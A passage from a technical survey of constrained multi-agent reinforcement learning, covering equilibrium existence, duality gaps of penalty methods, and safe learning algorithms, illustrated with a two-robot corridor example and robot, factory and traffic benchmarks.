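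Their proof also has to prevent simultaneous best responses from breaking the limit. At (1/2, 1/2), each robot's best response is always to enter the corridor, because the other enters only half the time. If both switch at once, they end up at (1, 1) with a cost of 1. Jordan and Kamgarpour therefore have the players respond one after another, which keeps every intermediate step within the limit. From (1/2, 1/2), the robot that responds first moves to 1, and the other has to stay at 1/2.

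Each connected piece of the permitted set can be shrunk continuously to a single point without leaving the piece. A fixed-point theorem from the 1940s and 1950s requires only this property, not convexity. Each piece therefore contains an equilibrium, so a permitted set in two pieces has at least two.

This theorem generally does not cover Markov games with several states, because an agent's value in them is usually not concave in its own policy. Jordan and Kamgarpour leave this case open. *Constrained Phi-Equilibria* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2023) relies on the existence of Altman and Shwartz's constrained equilibria for Markov games when every player can keep its costs below the limits by a fixed margin, whatever the others do. This condition is stricter than Debreu's, and the third car does not meet it either.

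Describing an agent's behaviour by its occupation measure instead of its policy recovers the convexity that policies lack. The occupation measure is how often the agent is in each state and takes each action there, with later steps discounted. *Constrained Markov games with transition probabilities controlled by a single player* (Altman, Sarkar and Solan, 2007) uses this description. When the other player's policy is fixed, the possible occupation measures form a convex set with flat sides, and reward and cost are both linear in the measure. Dividing the frequency of an action in a state by the frequency of that state gives the policy back. The same description works for one agent in any discounted Markov game with finitely many states and actions, as long as the others' policies are stationary and held fixed. The safety margin stops the agent's set of choices from changing abruptly when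 the others' policies change slightly.

### Whether agents care about one another's limits

With a shared limit, an agent that changes its policy must still keep the whole group within bounds. Altman and Solan (2009), in *Constrained Games*, argued that assumptions of this kind have to be part of the model. Each player's own payoff and own limits do not determine the equilibria. One must also specify how much each player values the fact that the others meet their limits. They studied three possible attitudes and found completely different equilibrium behaviour. Altman, Sarkar and Solan define the attitudes for two players with opposed interests:

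- Joint: every limit applies to both players.
- Indifferent: a player does not care whether the other meets its limits.
- Aggressive: a player's main aim is to prevent the other from meeting its limits, and its own payoff comes second.

Suppose that only the first robot, rather than both, has to keep pq at or below 1/2. The second robot then always enters the corridor if p is above 1/3, so the first alone has to meet the limit by reducing p to 1/2. The equilibria at (0, 0) and (1/3, 1/3) remain, but the curve shrinks to the single point (1/2, 1), and the pair can no longer reach the reward of 3.09.

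With an aggressive player, there may be no equilibrium. This happens if the payoffs change so that the first robot gains from using the corridor and the second from using the detour. With these payoffs, the first robot always takes the corridor and the second never does if the limit is joint or the second robot is indifferent. An aggressive second robot, however, enters the corridor whenever p is above 1/2, to push the first over its limit. The first robot must then reduce p to 1/2. At that point the second can no longer cause a violation, so it goes back to the detour, and the first goes back to always using the corridor. The first robot can protect itself by never going above 1/2, but it then gives up half of its use of a corridor that the second would enter only to cause a violation.

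According to Altman, Sarkar and Solan, zero-sum games may have no equilibrium if the players are aggressive or the limits are joint, so they mostly study indifferent players. Jordan and Kamgarpour's conditions guarantee an equilibrium under joint limits in games with a single state. Even then, the game may lack the single value that zero-sum games without limits have. Suppose the first robot's payoff is p − q and the second's is q − p, with the joint limit pq ≤ 1/2. Each robot gains by entering the corridor as often as the limit allows, so every point on the curve pq = 1/2 is an equilibrium. The first robot's payoff ranges from 1/2 at (1, 1/2), where it always enters the corridor, to −1/2 at (1/2, 1), where the second robot always does.

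Indifference does not guarantee an equilibrium either. In a counterexample by Jordan and Kamgarpour, two players each choose a number between 0 and 1 and prefer it to be small. Each player's limit requires the other player's number to be at least 1/2. For example, two factories might each need the other to treat at least half of its waste. At any pair of numbers that meets both limits, either player can drop to 0 without breaking its own limit, so there is no equilibrium. If both players had to respect both limits, (1/2, 1/2) would be an equilibrium.

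The conference version of *Constrained Phi-Equilibria* required a player's deviation to keep every player's costs within the limits. Bernasconi and colleagues later corrected the definition to count only the deviating player's own costs. Their results had used the corrected definition from the start.

### How hard equilibria are to find

Even when an equilibrium exists, there may be no practical algorithm for finding it. Jordan and Kamgarpour note, citing a 1986 result by Witsenhausen, that even finding a product policy that meets the limits can be NP-hard. NP-hard problems are at least as hard as every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly, and most computer scientists expect that no efficient algorithm exists for them. The result holds even for two players and limits that are linear in each player's strategy separately, such as pq ≤ 1/2. The detour gives the robots an obvious safe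 choice, but a system with many conflicting limits may have none. For this reason, Jordan and Kamgarpour's log-barrier algorithm for potential games assumes that the agents start within the limits.

Limits on actions can be just as difficult as limits on average costs. *The Computational Complexity of Equilibria with Strategic Constraints* (2023) studies games in which players must avoid each other's strategies. In the extreme case, no player may use an action that another player uses with positive probability. Deciding whether a two-player matrix game has an equilibrium under this constraint is NP-complete, even if players only need to play approximate best responses.

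Finding a policy within the limits is much easier when policies can be correlated. The expected cost in a matrix game is linear in the probabilities of the joint actions, so linear programming finds a correlated policy within the limits if there is one. Correlation also lets the robots do better than anywhere on the curve. If a signal sends both into the corridor half of the time and both on the detour otherwise, the cost is 1/2 and the reward is 3.5. Neither robot gains by ignoring the signal.

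Boufous, El-Azouzi and colleagues (2023) defined a constrained correlated equilibrium for games with coupled constraints. A mediator draws a joint action and tells each agent only its own part. At equilibrium, no agent can gain by responding differently while keeping its expected costs within the limits.

Without constraints, a random mixture of two correlated equilibria is also a correlated equilibrium, and linear programming can find the best one. Bernasconi and colleagues showed in 2023 that this property fails under constraints. In the robot example, suppose the mediator chooses (0, 0) with probability 1/4 and (1, 1/2) with probability 3/4. Each of these equilibria earns 3, but the mixture's expected cost is only 3/8, below the limit of 1/2. The second robot can therefore enter the corridor one time in three when the mediator tells it to take the detour. This raises the cost to 1/2 and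 the reward to 3.17, so the mixture is not an equilibrium.

This can make a good equilibrium hard to compute. For any fixed fraction, however small, it is NP-hard to find an approximate constrained correlated equilibrium that achieves at least that fraction of the best possible value, if the permitted error shrinks as the number of actions grows. But when the number of players is fixed, and either the number of limits or the number of actions is also fixed, Bernasconi and colleagues can find an approximately optimal equilibrium in polynomial time. A matrix game with a few vehicles and one collision limit is therefore one of the easier cases.

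Their 2023 paper left open whether finding *any* constrained correlated equilibrium is also hard. *The Complexity of Correlated Equilibria in Generalized Games* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2025) shows that the problem is PPAD-complete, like finding a Nash equilibrium without constraints. This holds even for coarse correlated equilibria, where agents must decide whether to deviate before seeing their recommended action.

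The core of the proof is a construction in which constraints force the players' behaviour to solve a Nash equilibrium problem, even though the players may correlate their actions. A simplified version with two players works as follows.

1. The game is zero-sum. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, each player earns at least as much from following the mediator as from any permitted policy of its own, played against the other's average behaviour. Adding the two players' conditions cancels the payoffs from following the mediator, because they sum to zero. These were the only terms that depended on how the players coordinate.
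2. The first player has limits that force its action probabilities to equal the second player's. Call these common probabilities h. The first player's only permitted deviation is then to play h independently, while the second player may deviate to any policy y.
3. Let B(h, y) be the second player's expected payoff if the first player draws its action from h and the second independently draws from y. The sum of the two conditions reduces to B(h, h) ≥ B(h, y) for every y, so h is a best response to itself.
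4. The payoffs B can encode any two-player game in such a way that finding h amounts to finding a Nash equilibrium of that game.

The full proof starts from a network of players who each play separate two-player games with their neighbours. Each player gets a left and a right copy, and the limits force the left copy to match the right copy's action probabilities. Left copies play zero-sum games only against right copies. Without the limits, linear programming would solve these games in polynomial time, so the limits alone make them hard.

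The result matters for independent learners, whose average play can approach a coarse correlated equilibrium when there are no constraints. Bernasconi and colleagues give the example of automated bidders in online advertising, which learn in a similar way under a budget that depends on everyone's bids. The result implies that no efficient method, centralised or decentralised, can find an accurate constrained equilibrium in every such game unless all PPAD problems can be solved efficiently. Their 2023 paper showed that an efficient decentralised learning algorithm exists when each player's limits depend only on that player's own strategy. When the limits are coupled, the best known method takes time of order k^(log k) with k actions, for a fixed number of players and a fixed error in the payoffs. This grows faster than any polynomial, and under a standard assumption about PPAD no method can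 do much better.

The 2025 proof does not cover limits that all agents are jointly responsible for, because its matching limits apply only to the left copies. If they also applied to the right copies, neither copy could change its probabilities alone, so any independent policies with equal probabilities would form an equilibrium. In two-player zero-sum games, whether the players share their limits can decide whether finding an equilibrium is tractable. Jordan and Kamgarpour cite results that it is intractable in general when the players have different coupled limits, even if each player's payoff is concave in its own strategy. Efficient methods exist when the players share the limits and the permitted set is convex as a whole, a condition that the robots' limit does not meet.

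## Why penalties can fail and which algorithms replace them

The usual way to handle a cost limit is the Lagrangian method, which replaces the limit with a penalty. The agents play a game without limits in which they receive a penalty of λ for every unit of expected cost, and λ rises or falls until the cost matches the limit. This works well for a single agent, but several agents who randomise separately can end up with a policy that breaks the limit.

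### Putting a price on cost

For one agent with value V(π), expected cost C(π) and limit α, the Lagrangian is

L(π, λ) = V(π) + λ(α − C(π)), with λ ≥ 0.

At a fixed price, maximising L is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with reward r − λc. Let d(λ) be the maximum. It is never below the best value achievable within the limit, because a policy that meets the limit has α − C(π) ≥ 0 and therefore L ≥ V. The method looks for the price at which d(λ) is lowest. In practice, the agent alternates between improving its policy at the current price and updating the price by

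λ ← max(0, λ + κ(C(π) − α)),

where κ is a step size. The duality gap is the difference between the lowest d(λ) and the best value within the limit.

In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) proved that this gap is zero for one agent. The result is not obvious, because *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that the value is not concave in the policy. For finitely many states and actions, the result holds because occupation measures form a convex set, and reward and cost are linear in them. If we plot each policy's cost and reward as a point, the points therefore fill a convex region. A penalty weight λ corresponds to a straight line with slope λ, raised until it just touches the region. Because the region is convex, every point on its upper edge has such a line touching it, so a suitable weight exists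 for every limit that the agent can meet with some margin.

Even when the duality gap is zero, the optimal λ can produce a policy that exceeds the cost limit. Take the agent from the first section, with a safe action (reward 0, cost 0), a risky one (reward 1, cost 1) and a limit of 1/2. At λ = 1, L is 1/2 however often the agent takes the risk, so always taking it also maximizes L, even though its cost is 1. During learning, λ hovers around 1 while the policy flips between the two actions. Averaged over the run, the agent takes the risk half of the time, and a lone agent can convert that average into a single policy. Paternain and colleagues add that their result does not make every constrained problem solvable, and that it holds only approximately when the agent's policies come from a restricted family, such as those a neural network can represent.

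### The duality gap of the two robots

The penalty method is attractive for teams because it preserves the structure of a potential game. Alatur and colleagues showed that penalizing every agent at the same rate for the common cost turns a constrained potential game into an unconstrained one, which independent policy gradient can handle. Earlier papers had reported good experimental results with this method in cooperative games, but without guarantees. Alatur and colleagues used the two-robot game as a counterexample to show that no general guarantee is possible.

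The robots earn 3 − p − q + 3pq and must keep pq at or below 1/2. Their best independent policies are p = q = √(1/2) ≈ 0.707, with a reward of 4.5 − √2 ≈ 3.09. (One line of the paper prints this value as 3.) With a price, the problem becomes to maximise

L = 3 − p − q + 3pq + λ(1/2 − pq).

This is linear in p for fixed q and in q for fixed p, so some pair of deterministic policies always attains the maximum.

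| Joint action | L at price λ | L at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Both take the detour | 3 + λ/2 | 3.5 |
| One takes the corridor | 2 + λ/2 | 2.5 |
| Both take the corridor | 4 − λ/2 | 3.5 |

The larger of 3 + λ/2 and 4 − λ/2 is lowest at λ = 1, where both equal 3.5. The duality gap is therefore 3.5 − 3.09 = 0.41. At λ = 1 the problem has exactly two solutions. In one, both robots take the detour, which is safe but earns only 3. In the other, both take the corridor, and their expected cost is 1, twice the limit. Nothing in the method favours the safe solution. No value of λ leads to the best independent policies either, because their L is 3.09 for every λ and d(λ) is never below 3.5.

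The robots also earn 3.5 with the shared signal from the previous section, which always sends them the same way. A central controller that chooses joint actions is a single agent, so its duality gap is zero. For any fixed λ, it has a deterministic optimal policy, which separate agents can carry out without a signal. The controller and the separate agents therefore have the same d(λ), and its minimum is the best value of a correlated policy. In a cooperative game where every agent sees the state, the duality gap equals the value the team loses by randomising separately.

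This loss appears as a dent in the plot of cost against reward. If the robots enter the corridor together with probability w, they can earn up to 3 + w with a signal but only 3 − 2√w + 3w without one. Both expressions equal 3 at w = 0 and 4 at w = 1. Between these points, the second curve sags below the straight line given by the first, so a line lowered from above touches the curve only at its ends. When the limit is below 4/9, the detour is the best choice for robots without a signal.

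Averaging over the run works for a single agent but fails here. If a solver finds the best joint policy at each price, the price again hovers around 1 and the robots alternate between both taking the detour and both taking the corridor. They earn an average of 3.5 at an average cost of 1/2, but only because they switch in the same rounds, with the round number serving as a shared signal. If each robot instead follows its own average policy, independently entering the corridor with probability 1/2, the pair earns 2.75, which is less than if neither ever used the corridor.

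Robots that learn by independent gradient steps have a different problem. Once both always take the corridor, neither leaves until the price λ exceeds 2, because a robot that leaves alone lowers the reward by 2 and saves λ. With κ = 0.01 and a starting price of 0, the price takes 400 rounds to reach 2, and each round has an expected cost of 1. Both robots then move to the detour, where they get a reward of 3 and stay whatever the price.

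Alatur and colleagues also constructed a version with no gap. The robots still earn 4 when both take the corridor, but they now earn 3 in every other case. Their reward is therefore 3 + pq, and the best value within the limit is 3.5. At λ = 1 the terms in pq cancel, so L equals 3.5 for every pair of policies. The solutions include both robots always taking the corridor, which breaks the limit, and each robot entering with probability 1/2. The second pair is safe but isn't an equilibrium, because either robot could raise the reward from 3.25 to 3.5 by always entering.

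### When a price is enough

Alatur and colleagues left open when price-based methods work in constrained potential games. For cooperative games, the comparison with a central controller gives part of the answer. The gap is zero if separate agents can match the best correlated policy. They can when that policy is deterministic. The buildings that share an electricity grid can also match it, as long as the limit applies to their expected total consumption. Nothing else links the buildings, so the problem is a linear programme in their occupation measures. The price then works much as it does in a market, although ties at the optimal price can leave the buildings with several solutions, some over the limit.

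Agents with different interests can also use penalties if they can follow a shared signal. *Learning Stationary Correlated Equilibria in Constrained General-Sum Stochastic Games* (2014) gives each agent its own penalty weight. With the weights fixed, learning approaches a correlated equilibrium of the penalised game. The weights then move towards the values that minimise each agent's d(λ).

Even a single-agent problem can have a duality gap if the agent does not know its environment exactly. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives a counterexample in which a transition probability lies between two bounds and the agent must meet its constraint in the worst case. The gap is positive unless the bounds are equal. The single-agent theorem therefore covers limits on expected cost in one given environment,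 not limits that must hold across a range of environments.

### Taking turns

If all agents but one keep their policies fixed, the remaining agent faces a constrained Markov decision process, for which prices work. Alatur and colleagues built their algorithm, CA-CMPG, on this fact. ("CA" stands for coordinate ascent, in which one improves a function by changing one variable at a time.) Each round has three steps:

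1. Every agent computes a policy that is within ε/2 of its best response to the others' current policies and keeps the joint policy within the limit.
2. The agents compare how much each of them would gain by switching.
3. If the largest gain exceeds ε/2, that agent alone switches. Otherwise, the algorithm stops.

When the algorithm stops, no agent can gain more than ε by switching policies alone. Each agent would gain at most ε/2 by switching to the policy it computed, and that policy is at most ε/2 short of the best. Each switch made before then raises the potential Φ by more than ε/2. With n agents, H steps and rewards between 0 and 1, replacing one agent's policy changes Φ by at most H, so Φ can rise by at most nH. The algorithm therefore needs at most 2nH/ε rounds, which is 240 for two agents, six steps and ε = 0.1.

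The agents must start within the limit. If they start outside it, the agent whose turn it is may have no policy that restores safety, just as a third car cannot prevent a collision between two others that are certain to collide. Even with a solver that tolerates tiny violations, the algorithm can get stuck at an unsafe policy that is not an equilibrium. With a single limit, the agents can in principle find a safe start by minimising the cost as if they were one agent, which yields a deterministic policy that they can carry out separately. However, the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. If the agents' transitions are separate and their costs add up, each agent can minimise its own share of the cost instead.

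A safe start does not guarantee a good result. The robots' cost is lowest, at 0, when at least one of them takes the detour. If both do, the algorithm stops at once with a reward of 3. If only one does, a single switch leads either to both taking the detour or to one robot always entering and the other entering half the time. Both outcomes also earn 3, so the algorithm does not reach 3.09 from any of these starts.

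When the transition probabilities are unknown, the agents estimate them from samples. The number of samples depends on ζ, the safety margin that an agent can always secure whatever the others do. For the robots, ζ is 1/2 because either can take the detour. With a simulator that returns a random next state for any state and action, the algorithm needs on the order of H⁸/(ε³ζ²) samples, ignoring logarithmic factors and the size of the game. Without a simulator, the agents must learn by acting, and keeping every policy they try within the limit raises the bound to order H¹⁰/(ε⁵c²). This requires the agents to know, at every turn, a policy with safety margin c, which is no larger than ζ. Halving the error ε takes 8 times as many samples with a simulator and 32 times as many with safe exploration. Both bounds grow with the sum of the agents' action counts rather than their product. For ten agents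 with five actions each, the sum is 50 and the product is almost ten million.

Alatur and colleagues tested the algorithm on a four-by-four grid with known transitions. Two agents started in the same corner and had six steps to collect rewards, the largest being 10 at a target cell. They shared the sum of their rewards. Colliding on any cell other than the start and the target had a cost of 1, and the expected cost could be at most 0.1. In 20 runs, the agents began with a cost of 0 and converged to policies with a cost close to the limit. In the paper's example, they collide once with probability 0.1. When a penalty on collisions replaces the limit, one solution for the whole team has them collide in every run.

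A test with eight agents in a two-state congestion game is less informative, because the agents' expected cost could never exceed the limit of 1/2. They could incur a cost of 1 only in the first step and only in the unsafe state, where they started half the time.

### Learning at the same time

Turn-taking requires agents to wait for one another and compare their gains, which competing companies, for example, may refuse to do. Jordan, Barakat and He (2024), in *Independent Learning in Constrained Markov Potential Games*, designed an algorithm in which all agents update at once and observe only the state, their own actions and rewards, and the common cost. In each round, starting from the joint policy πₜ, the agents look for a policy π that maximises

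Φ(π) − ‖π − πₜ‖²/(2η)

subject to

C(π) + ‖π − πₜ‖²/(2η) + β ≤ α,

where ‖π − πₜ‖² is the squared distance between the policies and β is a small safety margin. The distance terms are called proximal terms because they keep the new policy close to the old one. If η is small enough, they also outweigh the irregular curvature of Φ and C, and the problem has a single solution that gradient steps can find. As the policies settle, the distance shrinks to zero and only the margin β separates the modified limit from the real one.

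As in potential games without limits, the agents can follow their own gradients without knowing Φ. Within a round, every agent repeats the following steps:

1. It estimates the expected cost of the current joint policy.
2. If the cost is acceptable, it takes a small step that raises its own reward. If not, it takes a step that lowers the common cost.
3. It adds a pull back towards its policy at the start of the round.

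With exact gradients, the algorithm needs on the order of 1/ε⁴ steps, split into 1/ε² rounds of 1/ε² steps each. With sampled gradients, it needs 1/ε⁷ samples, so halving the error ε takes 128 times as many. Jordan and colleagues compare this with 1/ε⁵, the best known rate without constraints, and note that constraints add the same factor of 1/ε² when agents take turns. At least one policy during the run is guaranteed to be an approximate constrained equilibrium, but it may not be the last one.

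The agents are less independent than the protocol's name suggests. They must all run the same algorithm and incur the same cost. The analysis assumes that, at the end of each round, they all adopt their policies from the same randomly chosen step, so in effect they share a random number. They also need a safe starting point and a uniform safety margin.

Jordan and colleagues ran simulations with two, four and eight factories that chose between clean and dirty production. Dirty production earned more, but if any factory chose it, all of them paid a pollution tax in the next step. The constraint was a minimum for total production, which the learned policies approximately met. In a second simulation, small electricity producers kept their total supply within a bound on average. Neither test resembles collision avoidance, where approximate compliance may not be enough.

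A log-barrier method keeps the agents within the limits throughout. Jordan and Kamgarpour give each agent a bonus of η log(α − C) for every limit, where η sets the strength of the bonus. The bonus falls towards minus infinity as the cost C approaches the limit α, so its gradient pushes the agents back. Since all agents receive the same bonus, the modified game is still a potential game.

A barrier only works if no step jumps over it. Jordan and Kamgarpour therefore cap the step size at a fixed fraction of the remaining slack α − C, and reduce it further near the limit, where the barrier curves sharply. Because the steps are small, the method needs on the order of 1/ε³ rounds, compared with 1/ε² for similar games without shared limits. They tested it on a two-player game with the limit x₁x₂ ≤ 0.15, which has the same shape as the robots' limit, and on a routing game in which five players shared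 two links of limited capacity. In both games, every strategy stayed within the limits during learning.

Simultaneous steps can also lead the robots to a better equilibrium than turn-taking. Suppose both robots start by entering the corridor with probability 1/2. With turn-taking, they end up at (1, 1/2) or (1/2, 1) and earn 3.00. With the log barrier and η = 0.01, they raise their probabilities together to about 0.703, where they earn 3.08 and the cost is 0.49. Small simultaneous steps let one robot hold back while the other enters more often, even when they start just inside the limit near (1, 1/2). But robots that start near the detour still end up there.

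| Method | Who updates | Bound with exact information | Within the limit during learning | Games covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn-taking | One agent per round | 2nH/ε rounds, each with n constrained problems to solve | Yes | Markov potential games |
| Proximal | All at once | Order 1/ε⁴ gradient steps | Not guaranteed | Markov potential games with a common cost |
| Log barrier | All at once | Order 1/ε³ gradient steps | Yes | Single-state potential games with concave payoffs |

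The bounds in the table are not directly comparable, because one round of turn-taking takes much more computation than one gradient step. The log-barrier result assumes exact gradients. Jordan and Kamgarpour leave sampled gradients and Markov games with several states to future work, so their faster rate does not yet apply where the proximal method does.

### Opposed agents with a common budget

None of these algorithms covers players with opposed interests, because they all rely on a potential that rises as agents improve. *Provably Efficient Generalized Lagrangian Policy Optimization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ding, Wei and colleagues, 2023) returns to Lagrangian penalties for a class of two-player zero-sum Markov games. Each player has its own state, which the other cannot influence. The reward depends on both players and may change arbitrarily between episodes. The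 limit applies to the sum of the two players' expected costs, as with a shared budget.

In these games, the expected reward is linear in each player's occupation measure when the other's is fixed, and the total cost is a sum of two linear terms. A team that jointly maximises such a reward can still face several separate peaks, as the robots do. But when one player maximises and the other minimises, the problem is concave for the maximiser and convex for the minimiser, as Lagrange-multiplier methods require.

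It is less obvious who should pay. Subtracting a penalty from the single zero-sum payoff would punish the maximising player for a violation and reward the minimising player for the same violation. Ding and colleagues therefore adopt the joint attitude from the previous section and charge each player separately. Each episode has four steps:

1. From past visits to each state, the algorithm works out which transition probabilities are plausible for each player.
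2. It adjusts each player's occupation measure to improve that player's reward minus the priced cost. The new measure must be possible under some plausible model and stay close to a slightly randomised version of the old one.
3. It adds the latest total cost minus the budget to the price, but never lets the price fall below zero.
4. The players carry out the resulting policies and record what they observe.

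After T episodes, both the regret and the violation are at most of order √T. Regret is the sum of the two players' shortfalls against a constrained equilibrium computed in hindsight. Ignoring constants, the bound on the average per episode is 1/100 after 10,000 episodes, and halving it takes four times as many episodes. A player can reduce its regret by exceeding the budget, so neither bound is very informative without the other.

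The bound applies to the total violation across episodes, where episodes under budget offset those over it, so it is of little use against collisions. The algorithm requires that some policy be safe with a margin, but it can start from an unsafe one and may exceed the budget while it learns. Every update uses both players' occupation measures, so opponents who keep their policies secret could not run the algorithm separately.

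The result depends on separate transitions. If one player's actions could change the other's state, how often each player visits its states would depend on both policies, and the sets of possible occupation measures would no longer be separate. Ding and colleagues suggest, but do not prove, that their approach extends to games in which a single player controls the transitions. Even with separate transitions, their setting excludes a collision limit such as pq ≤ 1/2, because pq cannot be split into a sum of individual costs.

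## Dividing responsibility for a joint safety limit

The algorithms in the previous section rely on agents that take turns, run the same procedure or share a random number. But after training, an agent usually has to act only on what it observes itself, while the limit still depends on what all the agents do. The designer or the learning algorithm must therefore set how much of the joint limit each agent may use.

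The simplest solution for the two robots is to cap each robot's probability of taking the corridor. If the product of the two caps is at most 1/2, the pair meets the limit pq ≤ 1/2 as long as each robot stays within its cap. Each robot can do this without access to the other's policy, but choosing good caps requires knowledge of the whole game.

| Arrangement | Best reward within the limit |
|---|---|
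| Caps of 0.707 and 0.707 | 3.09 |
| Caps of 1 and 1/2 | 3.00 |
| Shared signal | 3.50 |

All three arrangements limit only the average cost. With caps of 0.707, both robots can be in the corridor in half of all runs. If they must never be there together, one of them needs a cap of 0, and the only equilibrium is for both to take the detour and earn 3. A shared signal doesn't help here, because the best safe joint action is the same in every run.

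### Updating one agent after another

Gu, Kuba and colleagues introduced two algorithms for keeping average costs within limits in *Safe multi-agent reinforcement learning for multi-robot control* (2023), and later researchers often use them as baselines. Both represent policies as neural networks and use information about the whole team during training, but after training each agent acts on its own observations.

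The first algorithm, Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation (MACPO), updates the agents one at a time. When an agent's turn comes, the algorithm

1. estimates how changes to the agent's policy would affect the team's reward and the shared cost, given the new policies of the agents that have already updated;
2. finds the change that raises the estimated reward most while keeping the estimated cost within the limit and the new policy close to the old one, in a "trust region" where the estimates should be reliable;
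3. reduces the size of the change if necessary, or takes a step that lowers the cost if no permitted change meets the limit.

The robot example shows why it matters that agents update one at a time and in small steps. Suppose the robots start at (1/2, 1/2) and each can change its probability by at most 0.1 per turn. They move through (0.6, 0.5), (0.6, 0.6), (0.7, 0.6) and (0.7, 0.7) to (0.714, 0.7), where the cost reaches the limit of 1/2 and the reward is 3.09. If each robot instead made its full best response on its turn, the final reward would be 3.00. If both took the last small step at once, each assuming the other would stay at 0.7, the cost would be 0.51.

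In theory, this procedure has bounds on how much the reward improves and how far the cost can exceed the limit. *SafeDiSTL* explains that these bounds do not guarantee safety in practice because the algorithm estimates reward and cost from samples, approximates them locally and tries only a finite number of step sizes. *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Convergence to Generalized Nash Equilibrium* (Li and Azizan, 2024) adds that MACPO has no proof of convergence.

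The second algorithm, MAPPO-Lagrangian, adds a penalty to MAPPO, a standard policy gradient method for teams. It estimates each action's advantage, which is how much better the outcome is than the policy's average in that state. It then subtracts λ times the corresponding estimate for cost, and raises λ when the cost is too high. Its update takes less computation than MACPO's, but it has no comparable bounds and, because it uses a penalty, it is subject to the duality gap.

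### Charging agents according to their influence

MAPPO-Lagrangian derives every agent's penalty from the same shared cost, even if only one agent could have prevented the violation. Suppose three robots are pushing a package towards an obstacle, and only one can steer it aside. The other two should keep pushing forward. If all three get the same penalty, they may all learn to push less and never deliver the package.

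*SafeDiSTL* (October 2026) addresses this problem by splitting the cost:

1. The designer states the requirement in signal temporal logic, a formal language for conditions over time, such as "the package never touches an obstacle". Each run receives a robustness score, the smallest margin by which it met the condition, which is negative if it violated the condition.
2. The cost of a run is the depth of its worst violation. The algorithm records this cost in increments, at the steps where the violation becomes deeper than at any earlier point in the run.
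3. Using a simulator that it can differentiate, the algorithm calculates how strongly a small change in each agent's action at that step would affect the robustness of the whole run.
4. It divides the increment in proportion to these sensitivities. Each agent learns from its own share, while λ still depends on the undivided cost.

For example, if the violation grows by 0.06 and the three agents' sensitivities are 4, 1 and 1, the agents are charged 0.12, 0.03 and 0.03, which average 0.06.

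Sharing the cost according to each agent's sensitivity can misplace blame. If we apply the rule to the robots' probabilities at (1, 1/2), a small change in p changes the cost half as much as the same change in q. The second robot would therefore bear two thirds of the cost, although it enters the corridor only half as often as the first. The rule also ignores direction, so an agent pushing the package away from the obstacle can receive a large share. The shares add up to the right total, but the resulting policy gradient can differ systematically from the gradient of the shared cost, so the method is not guaranteed to meet the limit.

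The first benchmark was the package task, with one to three obstacles. The results for one obstacle are averages over six training runs, each tested from 500 starting positions.

| Method | Reached the goal | No violation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO, no limit | 75.7% | 10.4% | 8.8% |
| MACPO | 0.0% | 9.1% | 0.0% |
| MAPPO-Lagrangian | 33.9% | 33.4% | 7.0% |
| Incremental cost, equal shares | 0.5% | 74.4% | 0.2% |
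| Incremental cost, shares by sensitivity | 42.2% | 82.0% | 35.6% |

The last two rows give the fairest comparison because both teams used one network for all agents, while MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian trained a separate network for each. With equal shares, the team avoided violations mainly by failing to deliver the package. A different rule for updating λ raised its rate of safe deliveries to 5.6%, still far below the sensitivity method's 35.6%. With three obstacles, the sensitivity method's advantage almost disappeared. It delivered the package safely in 3.5% of runs, compared with 2.2% for MAPPO-Lagrangian, and violated the limit slightly more often.

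In the second benchmark, four agents had to pass through two barriers without losing radio contact. The sensitivity method succeeded safely in 43.9% of runs, compared with 32.8% for MAPPO-Lagrangian and 2.6% for equal shares. The two leading methods kept contact about equally often, in 54.7% and 56.6% of runs, so the sensitivity method's advantage came from reaching the goal more often.

The third benchmark was a traffic network in which six outer regions send vehicles through a shared core and must keep the number of vehicles there below a limit. The table gives each result as a percentage of MAPPO's.

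| Method | Completed trips | Time above the limit |
|---|---|---|
| MACPO | 47.6% | 0.0% |
| MAPPO-Lagrangian | 42.5% | 0.9% |
| Incremental cost, equal shares | 78.6% | 0.5% |
| Incremental cost, shares by sensitivity | 71.4% | 0.3% |

Here equal shares allowed more traffic, with about the same time spent above the limit. This may be because vehicles from every region add to the same total, so the regions differ less in their influence on the cost than three robots around a package do.

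### Keeping track of prices locally

In a large network, agents may be unable to observe the whole system or know every penalty weight. *Distributed Primal-Dual Algorithm for Constrained Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning under Coupled Policies* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) considers agents with individual limits whose next states depend on their neighbours' current states. An agent's behaviour can therefore make a neighbour exceed its limit, so the agent needs to take the neighbour's penalty weight into account.

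The agents' policies are coupled, meaning that each agent's choice depends on the states and policy parameters of all agents within κₚ links of it in the network. Each agent estimates the others' policy parameters and Lagrange multipliers, and refines these estimates by exchanging messages with its immediate neighbours. To compute its policy gradient, it uses only the rewards of agents up to κ + 2κₚ links away.

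Ignoring agents more than κ links away introduces an error of order γ^((κ+1)/κₚ), where γ is the discount factor and κₚ is the number of links over which policies depend on other agents. With γ = 0.9 and κ = 20, this factor is 0.11 if policies depend only on immediate neighbours (κₚ = 1) and 0.33 if they extend to two links. When policies depend on more of the network, κ must be much larger to achieve the same accuracy.

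Dai and colleagues wanted to avoid sharing prices globally because prices can reveal private information. But they also prove that the agents' estimates converge to the true values, so it is unclear how much privacy remains in the long run. They guarantee convergence to an approximate stationary point, where small changes to the policies or prices bring almost no improvement, and they distinguish this from a Nash equilibrium. Each cost depends only on one agent's own state and action, which excludes a joint limit such as pq ≤ 1/2.

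### Blocking unsafe joint actions

If even one violation is unacceptable, one option is a shield, a program that checks the agents' proposed actions before they carry them out. A shield needs a model of the environment and a definition of the unsafe states to compute in advance which joint actions leave the team able to stay safe. At each step, it replaces any combination of proposed actions that could lead to a violation. If the model is correct, the shield prevents violations from the first step of training, however bad the policies are.

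A centralised shield must take every agent's proposed action as input, and the number of possible combinations of actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. A factored shield reduces this work by using several smaller shields, each covering the agents in one part of the environment, such as a single junction. The smaller shields must coordinate when an agent crosses from one part to another.

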